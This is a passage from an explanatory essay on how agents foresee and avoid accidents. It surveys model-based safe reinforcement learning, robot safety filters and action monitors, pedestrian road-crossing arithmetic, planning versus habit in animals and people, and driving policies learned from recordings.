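The proof also requires a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Thomas and colleagues sketched an extension to worlds with chance but did not test it. They call an action irrecoverable if the probability of an accident is at least *p* even with the best later behaviour, and *q* is a lower limit on the probability that the accident comes within *H* steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty can satisfy their inequality only if *q*γ^*H* is greater than *p*. No penalty can, because γ^*H* is less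 than 1 and, as they point out, *q* cannot be greater than *p*. For the extension to work, the actions it forbids would have to be clearly riskier than those it allows.

### Four simulated robots

The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested uses the penalty formula but doesn't follow the theorem exactly. The agent first collects data by acting at random. It then repeatedly runs its policy for an episode, refits several networks that predict the next state, and trains the policy on a mix of 90% imagined steps and 10% real ones. The imagined rollouts start from states the agent has actually visited and last ten steps, which worked slightly better than five. Ideally they would last longer than *H*\*, but nobody knows *H*\* for these robots, and longer rollouts accumulate more error. The agent averages its networks' predictions instead of assuming the worst, because the pessimistic version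 was too cautious to explore well.

The robots were a one-legged hopper, a running "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid in a physics simulator. They earned reward for moving forward. A violation meant falling over for three robots and touching the ground with its head for the cheetah. Compared with four model-free methods designed for safety, the agent achieved similar or better rewards with a fraction of the violations. An otherwise identical model-based agent without the penalty learned about as efficiently but had more violations, so having a model was not enough. Raising *C* by hand reduced violations further and slowed learning.

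The violations did not fall to zero. An agent that begins with random actions and an untrained model cannot foresee its first falls.

To prevent an accident that has never happened, an agent has to predict what will happen and recognize it as an accident. Thomas and colleagues' agent learned to predict, but it did not have to learn from falls that falling is bad, because an engineer had specified this in advance. Unlike a model-free agent, an agent with a model can check the states it predicts, including ones it has never been in, against a list of bad states. The list also has to be complete. A pedestrian whose list contains cars but not trams could predict a tram's path perfectly and still step in front of it.

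### Learning which outcomes are bad

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list with a prediction. Its world model learns from the agent's experience to predict safety penalties as well as rewards, so the agent has to incur some penalties before it can predict them. It has versions with both kinds of planning.

The decision-time version samples many action sequences and predicts the reward and harm of each. If enough sequences stay within the limit on harm, it ranks those by reward. Otherwise it ranks all of them by harm, lowest first. It then samples new sequences near the best ones, and after several rounds the robot carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. The background version trains a policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps.

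In five navigation tasks with camera images, the background version earned about as much reward as an earlier model-based method and reduced costs by 94.3%. Its costs were close to zero, but these are the costs of finished agents, after two million steps of training. Among moving obstacles, the decision-time version earned more reward than the background version, perhaps because it could predict where the obstacles would go. In a box-pushing task, the background version learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly. The decision-time version had trouble finding this trick, possibly because its rollouts were too few and too short.

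Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its world model, so its predictions were exact. It still struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles. They attribute this to the planner's limited horizon and its lack of any estimate of safety violations beyond that horizon.

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the same limit. Their world model diverged when they rolled it out for more than ten steps, while their tasks took up to 500. Their method, ITES, uses two policies. A high-level policy picks a subgoal about ten steps away, and a learned cost model estimates how likely that subgoal is to be safe. A low-level policy learns to reach the subgoals, with a penalty if its imagined path leads into danger. The safety check takes place during training, and the finished robot acts without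 using the world model, although Gorbov and colleagues describe the method as checking actions before executing them.

The experiments compared ITES with SafeDreamer and other methods on two mazes for the ant robot and a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The ant received one penalty point for every step it spent too close to a wall, and the arm received one for every step the object spent in a hazard zone.

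| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success | ITES: cost | SafeDreamer: success | SafeDreamer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216.3 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

In the C-shaped maze, SafeDreamer kept its costs low mainly by standing still. To get around a wall, the ant has to move away from the goal, and a policy that follows the immediate reward never does. On an easier navigation task with a simulated car, SafeDreamer finished with a cost of 0 and a reward of 6.6, and ITES with a cost of 21.7 and a reward of 18.3. Both costs were under the limit of 40, so ITES did better by the rules of the test because its reward was higher, but a designer who wanted no violations would prefer SafeDreamer.

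"Safe" here means staying within a budget. In the W-shaped maze, where an episode lasts at most 500 steps, the ant trained with ITES spent an average of 183 steps per episode too close to a wall. Its training began with 30,000 random steps, after which the cost model could identify only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze.

### Robots that check an action before taking it

Several robot systems from 2026 run the check at decision time, and some shorten it by doing part of the work in advance. A latent safety filter, for example, uses a learned estimate of how close each situation is to an unavoidable failure, so the robot doesn't have to imagine the whole accident. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), the world model predicts one step ahead and the filter evaluates the result. If a filter rates a proposed action as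 too dangerous, it switches to a backup policy or corrects the action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter treats a safe and an unsafe state alike if the model's compact summary is the same for both.

Many robots now use policies that output a chunk of actions, a short sequence of commands, so a checker has a specific plan to examine. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) predicts the result of a planned grasp just before the gripper closes and aborts the grasp if it looks likely to fail. In 50 live attempts per task, the monitor caught 88% of the failing grasps on cups and wrongly stopped 8% of the good ones. With boxes, it caught every failure but also stopped a quarter of the good grasps. The monitor can only abort a grasp, so the rest of the robot's system has to find a better one.

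In *DreamAvoid* (2026), the robot normally follows its policy, but in the one or two seconds before a critical contact it samples several short action sequences, generates a short video of what each would lead to, and picks the best. This raised the success rate over four real tasks from 48.8% to 72.5%.

A pilot study for *DreamAvoid* shows that predicting an outcome can make warnings of failure more reliable. A general-purpose AI model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged whether each of 40 attempts to plug in a charger would fail. When it received the planned joint movements as numbers, it flagged all 22 failures, but also 17 of the 18 successes. When it instead watched a video of the predicted outcome, it caught only 16 failures but raised just two false alarms. This meant 16 of its 18 warnings were correct, compared with 22 of 39 when it had only the numbers.

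Generating video takes time. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-second delay for each *DreamAvoid* intervention. The paper's own system predicts compact summaries instead, and its planning cycle takes 108 milliseconds. The system searches for a correction only when a monitor detects that the robot has stopped making progress, and then returns control to the policy. This raised success on ten simulated tasks from 72.6% to 81.5%. However, the system is designed to finish the task and has no separate test for danger.

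*WAtcher*, by Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), is built to screen out dangerous actions. The policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which takes about a second to carry out. The policy's video predictor then forecasts, at low resolution, what the chunk would lead to. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, takes the current view, the commands and the predicted outcome, and gives a risk score to each command and to the chunk as a whole. If the highest score is below a threshold, the robot carries out the chunk. If not, it retreats a little way, looks again and proposes another. In simulation, three rejections in a row stop the robot. The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that takes 92 milliseconds.

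Safe-Guard lowered the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8% in 400 simulated trials, which used tasks it had trained on but new scenes. A robot that retreats often will have fewer accidents even if it retreats at the wrong moments, so in a smaller test Shan and colleagues rejected chunks at random, at the same rate as Safe-Guard. Random rejection lowered the share only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard lowered it to 10.0%. With a perfect detector, which rejected exactly the hazardous chunks, 3.8% of trials still had a hazardous event. Perhaps some of those robots were already in a state they couldn't recover from, or the retreat itself caused the accident.

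Imagination helped most with objects that slip or fall. The commands often imply a collision, since they direct the arm to where the table is. A conventional collision checker with the exact geometry of the scene reduced unwanted contacts from 52 to 11 in 400 trials. It reduced drops and falls only from 56 to 49, while Safe-Guard reduced them to 25.

Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard, a safety check that uses imagined outcomes, by staging 60 dangerous situations on a real robot arm. With no check, 43 led to a hazardous event. The number fell to 19 with a collision check based on depth cameras, 13 with a version of Safe-Guard that had no imagined outcomes, and 6 with the full system. In 60 control runs without obstacles, the full system raised three false alarms. The success rate on ordinary tasks was 74.0% with Safe-Guard on and 75.5% with it off.

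Safe-Guard learned to recognise hazards from accidents. Shan and colleagues disturbed the movements in expert demonstrations, carried out each resulting chunk of actions and recorded what happened. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous. All but 258 of the examples came from simulators, where a knife could reach a simulated hand without hurting anyone. On four simulated tasks outside its training data, Safe-Guard reduced hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%, a relative reduction of about 42%, compared with 60% on the tasks it was trained on.

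## How far ahead one must see and how fast one must decide

Safe-Guard checks about one second of movement, which may be enough for a robot arm at a table. A pedestrian who wants to be sure of getting across a road has to predict about five seconds ahead and see far enough to do so.

### The street in numbers

A person walking at 1.4 m/s takes 5 seconds to cross a road 7 m wide. In that time, a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers about 69 m. If the pedestrian can see 69 m of empty road, no car at that speed can arrive before they finish. With a shorter view, a car just out of sight could reach them while they are still crossing, and neither more careful looking nor a better world model removes that risk. The pedestrian needs slightly less than 69 m because they only have to be out of the car's path when it arrives, but they need more if the car is speeding.

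The driver also looks ahead. The car travels 13.9 m during one second of reaction time and another *v*²/(2 × 7), or 13.8 m, while braking at 7 m/s², so the driver needs about 28 m to stop. A pedestrian with a 40 m view may therefore step out in front of a hidden car and survive because the driver sees them in time. When the view is between 28 m and 69 m, the pedestrian relies, knowingly or not, on the driver's attention.

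| Speed | Distance the car covers in 5 s | Distance the driver needs to stop | Impact speed if someone steps out 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 42 m | 13 m | none |
| 40 km/h | 56 m | 20 m | none (just) |
| 50 km/h | 69 m | 28 m | 37 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 97 m | 46 m | 69 km/h |

The last column shows what happens when parked cars hide a child until the child steps out 20 m ahead. At 40 km/h the car stops just short of the child. At 70 km/h it covers 19.4 m before the brakes take effect, so it hits the child at almost full speed.

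The pedestrian can partly make up for parked cars by walking to their outer edge and looking again. If the cars take up 2 m of the road, crossing the remaining 5 m takes 3.6 seconds and requires a clear view of only 50 m. The view from there is also usually longer.

Darkness mainly affects the driver, since the pedestrian can see the headlights. If the driver can make out a person in dark clothes only within *d* metres, the highest speed *v* that still lets the driver stop in time satisfies *v* + *v*²/14 = *d*, with *v* in metres per second. This speed is about 64 km/h if *d* is 40 m and 40 km/h if *d* is 20 m.

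Slowing down therefore lets a driver see further ahead in time without better eyesight or predictions. A driver with 40 m of visible road sees 2.9 seconds ahead at 50 km/h and 5.8 seconds ahead at 25 km/h. The stopping distance also falls from 28 m to about 10 m. Slowing down helps a machine that plans slowly, too. A robot that needed 16 seconds per action, as the V-JEPA 2 planner does, would cover 22 m at walking pace before it had chosen its next action.

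### Catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent

A catastrophe is locally avoidable if a correction made just beforehand can still prevent it. For example, a pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb can avoid being hit by stepping back when they hear an engine. The catastrophes in the Atari games that Saunders and colleagues used were all of this kind, which is why a Blocker that judged one action at a time could work at all.

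In other cases the decisive error comes long before the harm. Suppose a lorry driver skips the morning brake check, and an hour later the brakes fail on a hill above a zebra crossing. By the time the driver sees someone on the crossing, the lorry is in an irrecoverable state because no available action can stop it. A monitor that checks only the next action would therefore find nothing to correct.

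The simulation has to extend from the decision to the accident. If the accident happens an hour after the decision, that takes 36,000 steps of a tenth of a second each, while the world model of Gorbov and colleagues diverged after about ten of its own steps. A fixed rule, such as checking the brakes every morning, prevents the accident without simulation, but someone has to know that the rule is needed. The child between the parked cars is an intermediate case, because the driver's decisive choice was to pass the cars at 50 km/h, a few seconds before the child appeared.

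### When planning saves the prey

Researchers can use simulated animals to measure how much sight and planning each contribute to survival. Mugan and MacIver put a simulated prey animal on a 15-by-15 grid in *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (2019) and *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020). The prey had to reach a refuge at least 14 moves away. A predator that was on average 1.5 times as fast chased it three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random.

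Some prey planned, using an accurate map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour to simulate up to 5,000 future states before each move. With four possible directions per move, this is enough to look six moves ahead (4⁶ = 4,096). Other prey acted by habit. They picked a complete route from a library, favouring routes that had worked before, and followed it blindly until they arrived or died. The routes came from planning prey that had survived, so the habitual prey did not have to discover them through their own mistakes. In real life, as Mugan and MacIver note, such routes would come from trial and error, over an animal's lifetime or over evolutionary time.

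In an empty arena, prey that saw further survived more often because they noticed the predator earlier. Seeing further made no significant difference when the prey could simulate only 100 states per move, but it did when they could simulate 1,000 or 5,000. Even so, habit did about as well as the best planning. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edge of the arena, so the prey had little to decide.

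Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. Planning beat habit clearly at medium levels of clutter, but not in nearly open or very crowded arenas. At medium clutter, the planning prey hid behind obstacles and drew the predator away from their destination, and no fixed route could match this. MacIver explains the other two cases in Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020). In the open, an animal can only "run in the opposite direction and hope for the best". In dense cover, it has few paths to choose from and can't see far enough to plan.

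Even at the best level of clutter, the planning prey died in roughly half the trials, judging by the 2019 paper's chart of average survival, which has a scale marked from 10% to 50%. A prey slower than its predator sometimes had no good move.

Clutter did not help short-sighted prey. In the arenas with the greatest variety of escape routes, Mugan and MacIver limited some planning prey to seeing one, three or five cells ahead. These prey did no better than habitual prey with a full view. Since the predator was often out of sight, they had to plan for every place it might be, and they made fatal mistakes. A pedestrian whose view is blocked by a parked van is in a similar position, since planning for every place a car might be works less well than seeing the car.

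Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning evolved mainly on land, where animals can see farther and have more time to respond. They calculate that an eye 10 mm across can make out a black disk 30 cm wide at 480 m in daylight and 135 m by starlight in air, but at only 7 m in coastal water. An underwater animal often has about a second to respond to what it sees, and an animal on land has perhaps a hundred times longer. Their explanation of how planning evolved is speculation. Their simulations do show that planning can help prey in some landscapes and not in others, but the simulated prey has a perfect map and a perfect model of its predator, so the advantage is probably an upper limit.

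### What thinking costs

Planning takes time because the possible sequences of actions multiply with each decision. *N* decisions with *K* options each make *Kᴺ* possible sequences (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, 2026). A pedestrian who could walk, stop or run at every half-second of a five-second crossing would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences to consider. Looking up a habit takes the same time however many decisions follow.

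The simulated predator waited while the prey planned, so slow planning did not put the prey at greater risk. One trial in a cluttered arena took about two hours of computing, and Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that no animal plans this way. The same kind of search was too slow when researchers later wanted an artificial agent to evade a threat in real time. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022) describes a method that needs much less computation. It uses the layout of the space to find places that might offer an opportunity and searches mainly toward them. In simulation, it matched the survival rates of animals.

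Measurements of brain activity give a rough idea of how fast people can simulate. Kuperwajs and colleagues report a fast process that takes 40 to 200 milliseconds per imagined step and a slower one, probably closer to conscious planning, that takes about 800 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, ten imagined steps take 2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 28 m. At 800 milliseconds, they take 8 seconds, and the car covers 111 m. These step times come from laboratory tasks, and picturing a car arriving doesn't take ten steps. But each second spent deciding adds about 14 m to the distance the pedestrian needs to see, so one second raises it from 69 m to 83 m.

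### Dividing the work between planning and habit

An agent that can both plan and act by habit needs a way to choose between the two. Daw points out in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that planning makes choosing an action slower but learning easier, because a planner only has to learn immediate rewards and what each action leads to next.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain runs both systems and gives control to whichever is less uncertain. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition* calls the planning system the "tree" and the habit system the "cache". Early on, the cached values are based on too little experience to be reliable, while the tree can combine a few observations into a usable plan. With practice the cached values stabilize, but the tree's answer still contains the errors of a long calculation,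 so control passes to habit. This would explain why the rats with long training kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted.

The rule can fail where accidents are rare. After 1,000 lucky crossings, the cached value of crossing carelessly appears very certain but is wrong. An agent that trusts whichever system is more certain would then rely on that value and stop looking ahead.

Much of the evidence that people use both systems comes from the two-step task. A person picks one of two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to its own second screen, but occasionally leads to the other symbol's screen. On the second screen, the person chooses again and may win money, with odds that change slowly. Suppose symbol A usually leads to screen 1, but this time it leads to screen 2 and the person wins. A model-free learner picks A again because a reward followed it, while a planner picks B because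 B usually leads to screen 2. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the original study found that people mix the two strategies.

Kuperwajs and colleagues cite two arguments against that reading. One is that a more sophisticated model-free learner could produce the planner's pattern, and the other is that people who seem model-free may be planning with a mistaken idea of the task. An experiment that disrupted brain activity gives some independent support for two systems. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, found that disrupting an area at the front of the right side of the brain made people's choices more model-free. Disrupting the matching area on the left impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity.

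Instead of using uncertainty to choose between planning and habit, an agent could compare the accuracy that planning would add with the time it would take. It could also combine the two within a single decision, using what Kuperwajs and colleagues call the plan-until-habit scheme. The agent simulates a few steps, then uses a stored value for everything after them. It searches further only if the result could change its choice enough to justify the delay. A pedestrian might simulate the next five seconds and rely on habit for the rest of the walk home. The scheme reproduces several findings about people, including that they plan fewer steps ahead under time pressure and gradually shift towards habit with training.

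An agent can also switch between habit and planning depending on where it is. Mugan and MacIver had some of their prey follow a habitual route through sheltered cells and start planning when it led into a well-connected area, where the predator could come from many directions. In the arenas where planning mattered, these prey spent 75–85% of their time following habit, and their survival rate was only 9% lower than that of prey that planned all the time. A pedestrian doing the same would walk along the pavement without much thought and start planning at the kerb. Rats in mazes do something similar. They pause at difficult junctions while activity in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, represents places further along the possible paths.

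To study planning in animals, experimenters have to set tasks that habit cannot solve. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) randomised both the start and the goal on every trial, so that a mouse could not rely on one memorised route.

People, too, stop to think selectively. In maze tasks, they think longest before the first move and when the goal is far away. Neural networks that can either move or spend the time on an imagined route learn a similar pattern. People may also do some of the thinking before they need it. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, propose that someone walking to a coffee shop may simulate a detour to the grocer's, store the result and later find the grocer's without planning. They call this multitask preplay.

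To test the idea, they taught people routes to some objects in a simple maze game, then asked them to fetch other objects near those routes. Each experiment had 100 participants. In one, people typically reused part of a learned path on two-thirds of the trials, even though it was longer than the best route, and they made their first move faster when they did. In another, a new shortcut reduced the best route from 61 steps to 55, but people still reused the old path on about three-quarters of the trials. Ordinary planning should have led to more use of the shortcut, so the result fits better with people reusing stored solutions.

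### A pedestrian with imperfect eyes

The sight-line calculation assumes that a pedestrian who sees a car also knows how far away it is, but distance gets harder to judge the further away the car is. To someone whose eyes are 1.6 m above the road, a point on the road 30 m away appears about 3.1° below the horizon, and one 60 m away about 1.5° below it. If the person misjudges the angle by a tenth of a degree, their estimate of the distance will be wrong by about 1 m at 30 m and about 4 m at 60 m.

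*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of error into a simulated pedestrian. Ten times a second, the pedestrian receives a noisy view of the car's position, combines it with earlier views to estimate the car's position and speed, and decides whether to go. It gains 20 points for a safe crossing, loses 20 for a collision, and receives a small penalty for delay. It also loses points for crossing while the car is looming, which means the car's image is growing quickly. The pedestrian learned its policy by trial and error over 45,000 simulated crossings.

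The researchers compared the results with data from 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. The participants stood at a zebra crossing on a road 5.85 m wide and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Cars approached at 25 or 50 km/h from 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away, and either kept going or stopped. The simulated pedestrian reproduced four patterns known from this and earlier experiments:

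- People are more likely to cross when the car will take longer to arrive.
- For the same arrival time, they are more likely to cross in front of a faster car, which is further away.
- When a car that is already close is giving way, they start crossing sooner if it approached slowly.
- They also start sooner if the car stops further from the crossing.

Only the version with both noisy vision and the dislike of looming cars showed all four. Its average crossing times differed from the human ones by 0.34 seconds, compared with 0.94 seconds for looming alone and 1.30 seconds for noise alone. The version with perfect vision and no dislike of looming was off by 2.90 seconds. It started crossing at once whenever the car was at least 2.3 seconds away, a gap that many people would refuse.

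In the simulation, the second pattern emerged as the best policy for someone with noisy vision, perhaps because the noise makes the arrival times of slower cars more uncertain. Wang and colleagues say they can't fully explain why. Psychologists have described the pattern as a bias in how people estimate arrival times, and it looks like a mistake because a faster car does more harm and the time available is the same. But the reward penalizes a collision at 25 km/h as much as one at 50 km/h, so the policy is best only for a pedestrian who doesn't care how hard the car hits.

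Once trained, the simulated pedestrian estimates the car's current position and speed, then looks up the values of going and waiting, which it learned partly through simulated collisions. It does not look ahead in the strict sense. The researchers do not claim that people learn to cross this way, so its match with human behaviour is weak evidence about whether people at the kerb are planning or following a habit.

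In this model the car ignores the pedestrian. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) lets the driver learn as well and compares the results with recordings from a real zebra crossing. The version that limited both sight and movement came closest, with an average position error of 2.87 m, compared with 4.60 m or more for the other versions. Even in that version, the pedestrian often went first in cases where the real car had gone first.

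The pedestrian in this second model also has to decide where to look. When there was no penalty for walking fast, it always crossed before the car and gave the car no special attention. When walking fast was penalized, it learned to look towards the approaching car.

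## Where knowledge of a danger comes from without the accident

People may predict an accident using knowledge from one source and judge that it would be bad using knowledge from another. A child can learn how fast cars move by watching them from a window, and learn that hard blows hurt by falling off a chair. The child can then be afraid of stepping in front of a car without ever having been hit. The other sources covered here are inheritance, other people, near misses, recordings and simulators. With most of these, at least part of the lesson comes from harm to someone else.

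### Inherited judgements

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) separated prediction from judgement in rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The solution disgusted the rats, and over at least 50 training trials they learned to turn away from the lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

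The researchers then gave the rats injections that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant. A control lever that had never predicted anything became no more attractive. Once the rats' salt levels recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

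A model-free learner could not have done this, because it would have needed new outcomes to raise the low value it gave the lever. The rats must have kept some record that the lever predicted salt, and some process in them reassessed the salt's value.

The experiment concerns a craving rather than a danger, but an inherited judgement could work the same way for both. It also does not show look-ahead. The salt had always arrived whether or not the rats gnawed the lever, so they were not choosing an action for its predicted result.

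*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) explains the result of the Dead Sea salt experiment by dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that is innate. The learning part predicts that salt is coming. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which the genome specifies, receive this prediction and respond according to the state of the body, using something like the rule "if I'm short of salt, salt is good". Salt deficiency can kill, so an animal that had to discover this rule by trial and error might die before learning it.

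Other rats in a similar position had to learn from experience that sugar water was worth seeking when they were thirsty. In an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, which Byrnes discusses alongside the first, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the experimenters later made them thirsty instead of hungry, only the rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. The others pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain.

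Byrnes suggests that the innate circuits respond to predictions about the next few seconds and get little or no signal about anything later. The salt came eight seconds after the lever, with nothing for the rat to do in between, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. The behavior of rats that had learned while hungry and were tested when full supports this. They kept pressing the lever for food but opened the flap to get it less eagerly.

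This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes has marked an earlier essay on the same rats, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as deprecated because of its mistakes. If it is right, an inherited judgement would help a pedestrian who sees a car coming at them, but not a lorry driver who skips the morning brake check, because the driver may know that brakes can fail and still feel no alarm.

### Learning from others

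Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, while those raised in laboratories usually are not. In 1984, Susan Mineka and colleagues let six young laboratory monkeys briefly watch their wild-reared parents react to snakes. Although no snake had bitten any of the young monkeys, five of the six developed an intense fear that had not faded three months later.

Michael Cook and Mineka later edited videos so that a monkey seemed to show the same terror of either a toy snake or some flowers. The monkeys that watched learned to fear the snake but not the flowers, so an inherited bias apparently determined which fears they could learn this way. Cars are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone to fear them, so children depend more on teaching.

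An adult can tell a child both facts in one sentence: "That car can't stop in time, and it would kill you." The child only has to listen, but the adult knows this because cars have killed other people.

A child who obeys such a warning may not be looking ahead at all. Much of what seems to be foresight in people may be behaviour they have picked up from others. School leavers apply to university largely because people around them do, and few compare how two different careers might turn out. On this view, culture has preserved habits that happened to work, and people can follow them without predicting very much. A child who stops at the kerb because a parent insists is following a rule, which looks like foresight until something changes. Visitors to London from countries that drive on the right often look the wrong way first, so the city has painted "look right" on the road at many crossings.

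The objection does not apply to the salt-starved rats, which had nobody to copy. It also seems stronger for plans that span years than for predicting a car's movement over five seconds.

Teaching a child the rule for crossing a road doesn't give the child the skill to apply it. In a 2018 virtual-reality study, Elizabeth O'Neal, Jodie Plumert and colleagues at the University of Iowa had children and adults each cross one lane of traffic 20 times. The virtual cars drove at about 40 km/h, two to five seconds apart. They hit the six-year-olds on 8% of crossings (an average of 1.6 times per child), the eight-year-olds on 6%, the ten-year-olds on 5% and the twelve-year-olds on 2%. They hit nobody aged 14 or over. The younger children had trouble judging the gaps and timing their first step. The twelve-year-olds were still slower than adults to step off the kerb, but they made up for it by waiting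 for bigger gaps.

Children can also practice crossing in a virtual street. David Schwebel and colleagues randomly assigned 231 children aged seven and eight to individual roadside lessons, virtual street practice, safety videos and websites, or no training. The roadside lessons and virtual practice both improved some of the children's crossing skills, while the videos and websites did little. Children seem to need practice at prediction as well as warnings, and they can get it in a simulation where collisions don't hurt. They already know that a real car would hurt them, so the virtual practice only has to teach timing. For a machine, the designer also has to set a penalty for collisions.

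### Reusing an accident, and learning from a near miss

Sometimes foresight draws on an accident that the same animal has already had. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2017) in which rats explored a straight track, half bright and half dark, and then received two mild foot shocks when they entered a zone at one end. When they returned to the track later, they tended to stop and turn round before they reached that zone.

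While a rat paused, cells in its hippocampus fired in the order they would if it walked on into the shock zone. *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, a review of such findings, takes this as a sign that the replay retrieves a memory to predict an outcome, here one to avoid. The replay came just before the rat turned away, which fits that interpretation but doesn't show that the replay caused the turn, because fear might have caused both.

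If the replay does guide the rat, the rat avoided further shocks by looking ahead, but only after receiving two. That is still far fewer than the thousands of catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues counted in their Atari games. The rat only needs to know that the end of the track is bad, and it can work out from its map which movements lead there.

A learner can draw the same lesson from a near miss as from an accident, without the harm, but only if it can imagine how the near miss might have gone. Suppose a pedestrian reaches the far kerb half a second before a car passes. Nothing bad has happened, so a model-free pedestrian receives the usual reward of 1. If the stored value for crossing at such moments was 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55, which makes the pedestrian slightly bolder. A pedestrian with a world model can imagine starting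 one second later, predict a collision, and become more careful.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so a learner that can use them has more to learn from. It can also learn from events that happened to someone else, if somebody recorded them.

### Learning to drive from recordings

Recordings of good drivers contain few accidents, which limits what a driving policy can learn from them. A policy that only imitates good drivers learns what to do in the situations they get into. They rarely drift towards the edge of the lane, so a policy that does has few examples of how to get back.

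Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, found a way to learn from mistakes that the recorded driver never made. Their method assumes that the world runs on rails, which means that nothing the car does affects anyone else. It then works in three steps:

1. A simple model of the car learns how steering, throttle and brake change its position, heading and speed.
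2. For every moment in a recording, the method places an imaginary car at each of 96 × 96 positions, with four speeds and five headings, and considers 28 possible actions. The other traffic moves exactly as it did in the recording. Starting from the last moment and working backwards, the method gives each action a value: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that can follow.
3. A network that sees only camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command learns to prefer the actions with high values.

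If the recorded driver braked behind a queue, the method also works out what would have happened if the driver had braked late or swerved, so nobody has to try either. This is background planning, because the finished network only reacts to its input.

Chen and colleagues defined what was bad through a reward they wrote by hand. The car earned 1 for holding the right position, heading and speed in its lane. Near other traffic or at a red light, it earned reward for standing still and braking. With these rules, the researchers found they did not need a separate penalty for collisions.

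The network completed 74% of its routes in dense traffic in a simulated town it had not seen. A system based on imitation completed 53%, and a model-free one completed 33% even though it had trained in that town. These results were good for the time, but the driving was not safe. In the unfamiliar town, the network also ran between 7 and 14 red lights per hour, more than the imitation system did in five of the six conditions.

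The value maps shown in the paper cover the next 1.25 seconds. That is just long enough for a car braking at 7 m/s² to stop from 8 m/s, the highest speed on those maps, which takes 1.14 seconds. Stopping from 50 km/h takes about 2 seconds. The world on rails also leaves out everything that depends on how others react, such as a driver behind who would brake or a pedestrian who would jump back.

Nobody could have been hurt in this project, because all the driving took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. An autopilot with access to the simulator's own data drove for about 69 hours, and the model of the car learned from 2,400 frames of random steering and braking. Collecting those frames with a real car would have required an empty car park.

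The company comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device, applied a related idea to real cars. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy inside a simulator learned from recordings of real driving. This policy passed all 24 lane-centring tests, while a policy trained by plain imitation passed 5. The tests provide little evidence about collision avoidance, because the policy only steered and a conventional cruise control did the braking.

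The company's 2026 release, *openpilot 0.11*, covers speed as well. Its simulator learned from 2.5 million minutes of customers' driving, or nearly five years. During training, random disturbances push the simulated car off course. The simulator receives one second of video from later in the real drive, so it can generate a correction that brings the car back to where the human driver ended up. The policy learns to copy that correction.

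This method uses recorded human driving as its standard of good driving. The policy can recover from errors that the drivers never made, but it never learns that a crash is bad, only that the recorded drivers were somewhere else. The evidence for the new version is also indirect, since the company reports that users switch on the policy's speed-control mode more often than before, but gives no accident rates.

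### Practising in an imagined game

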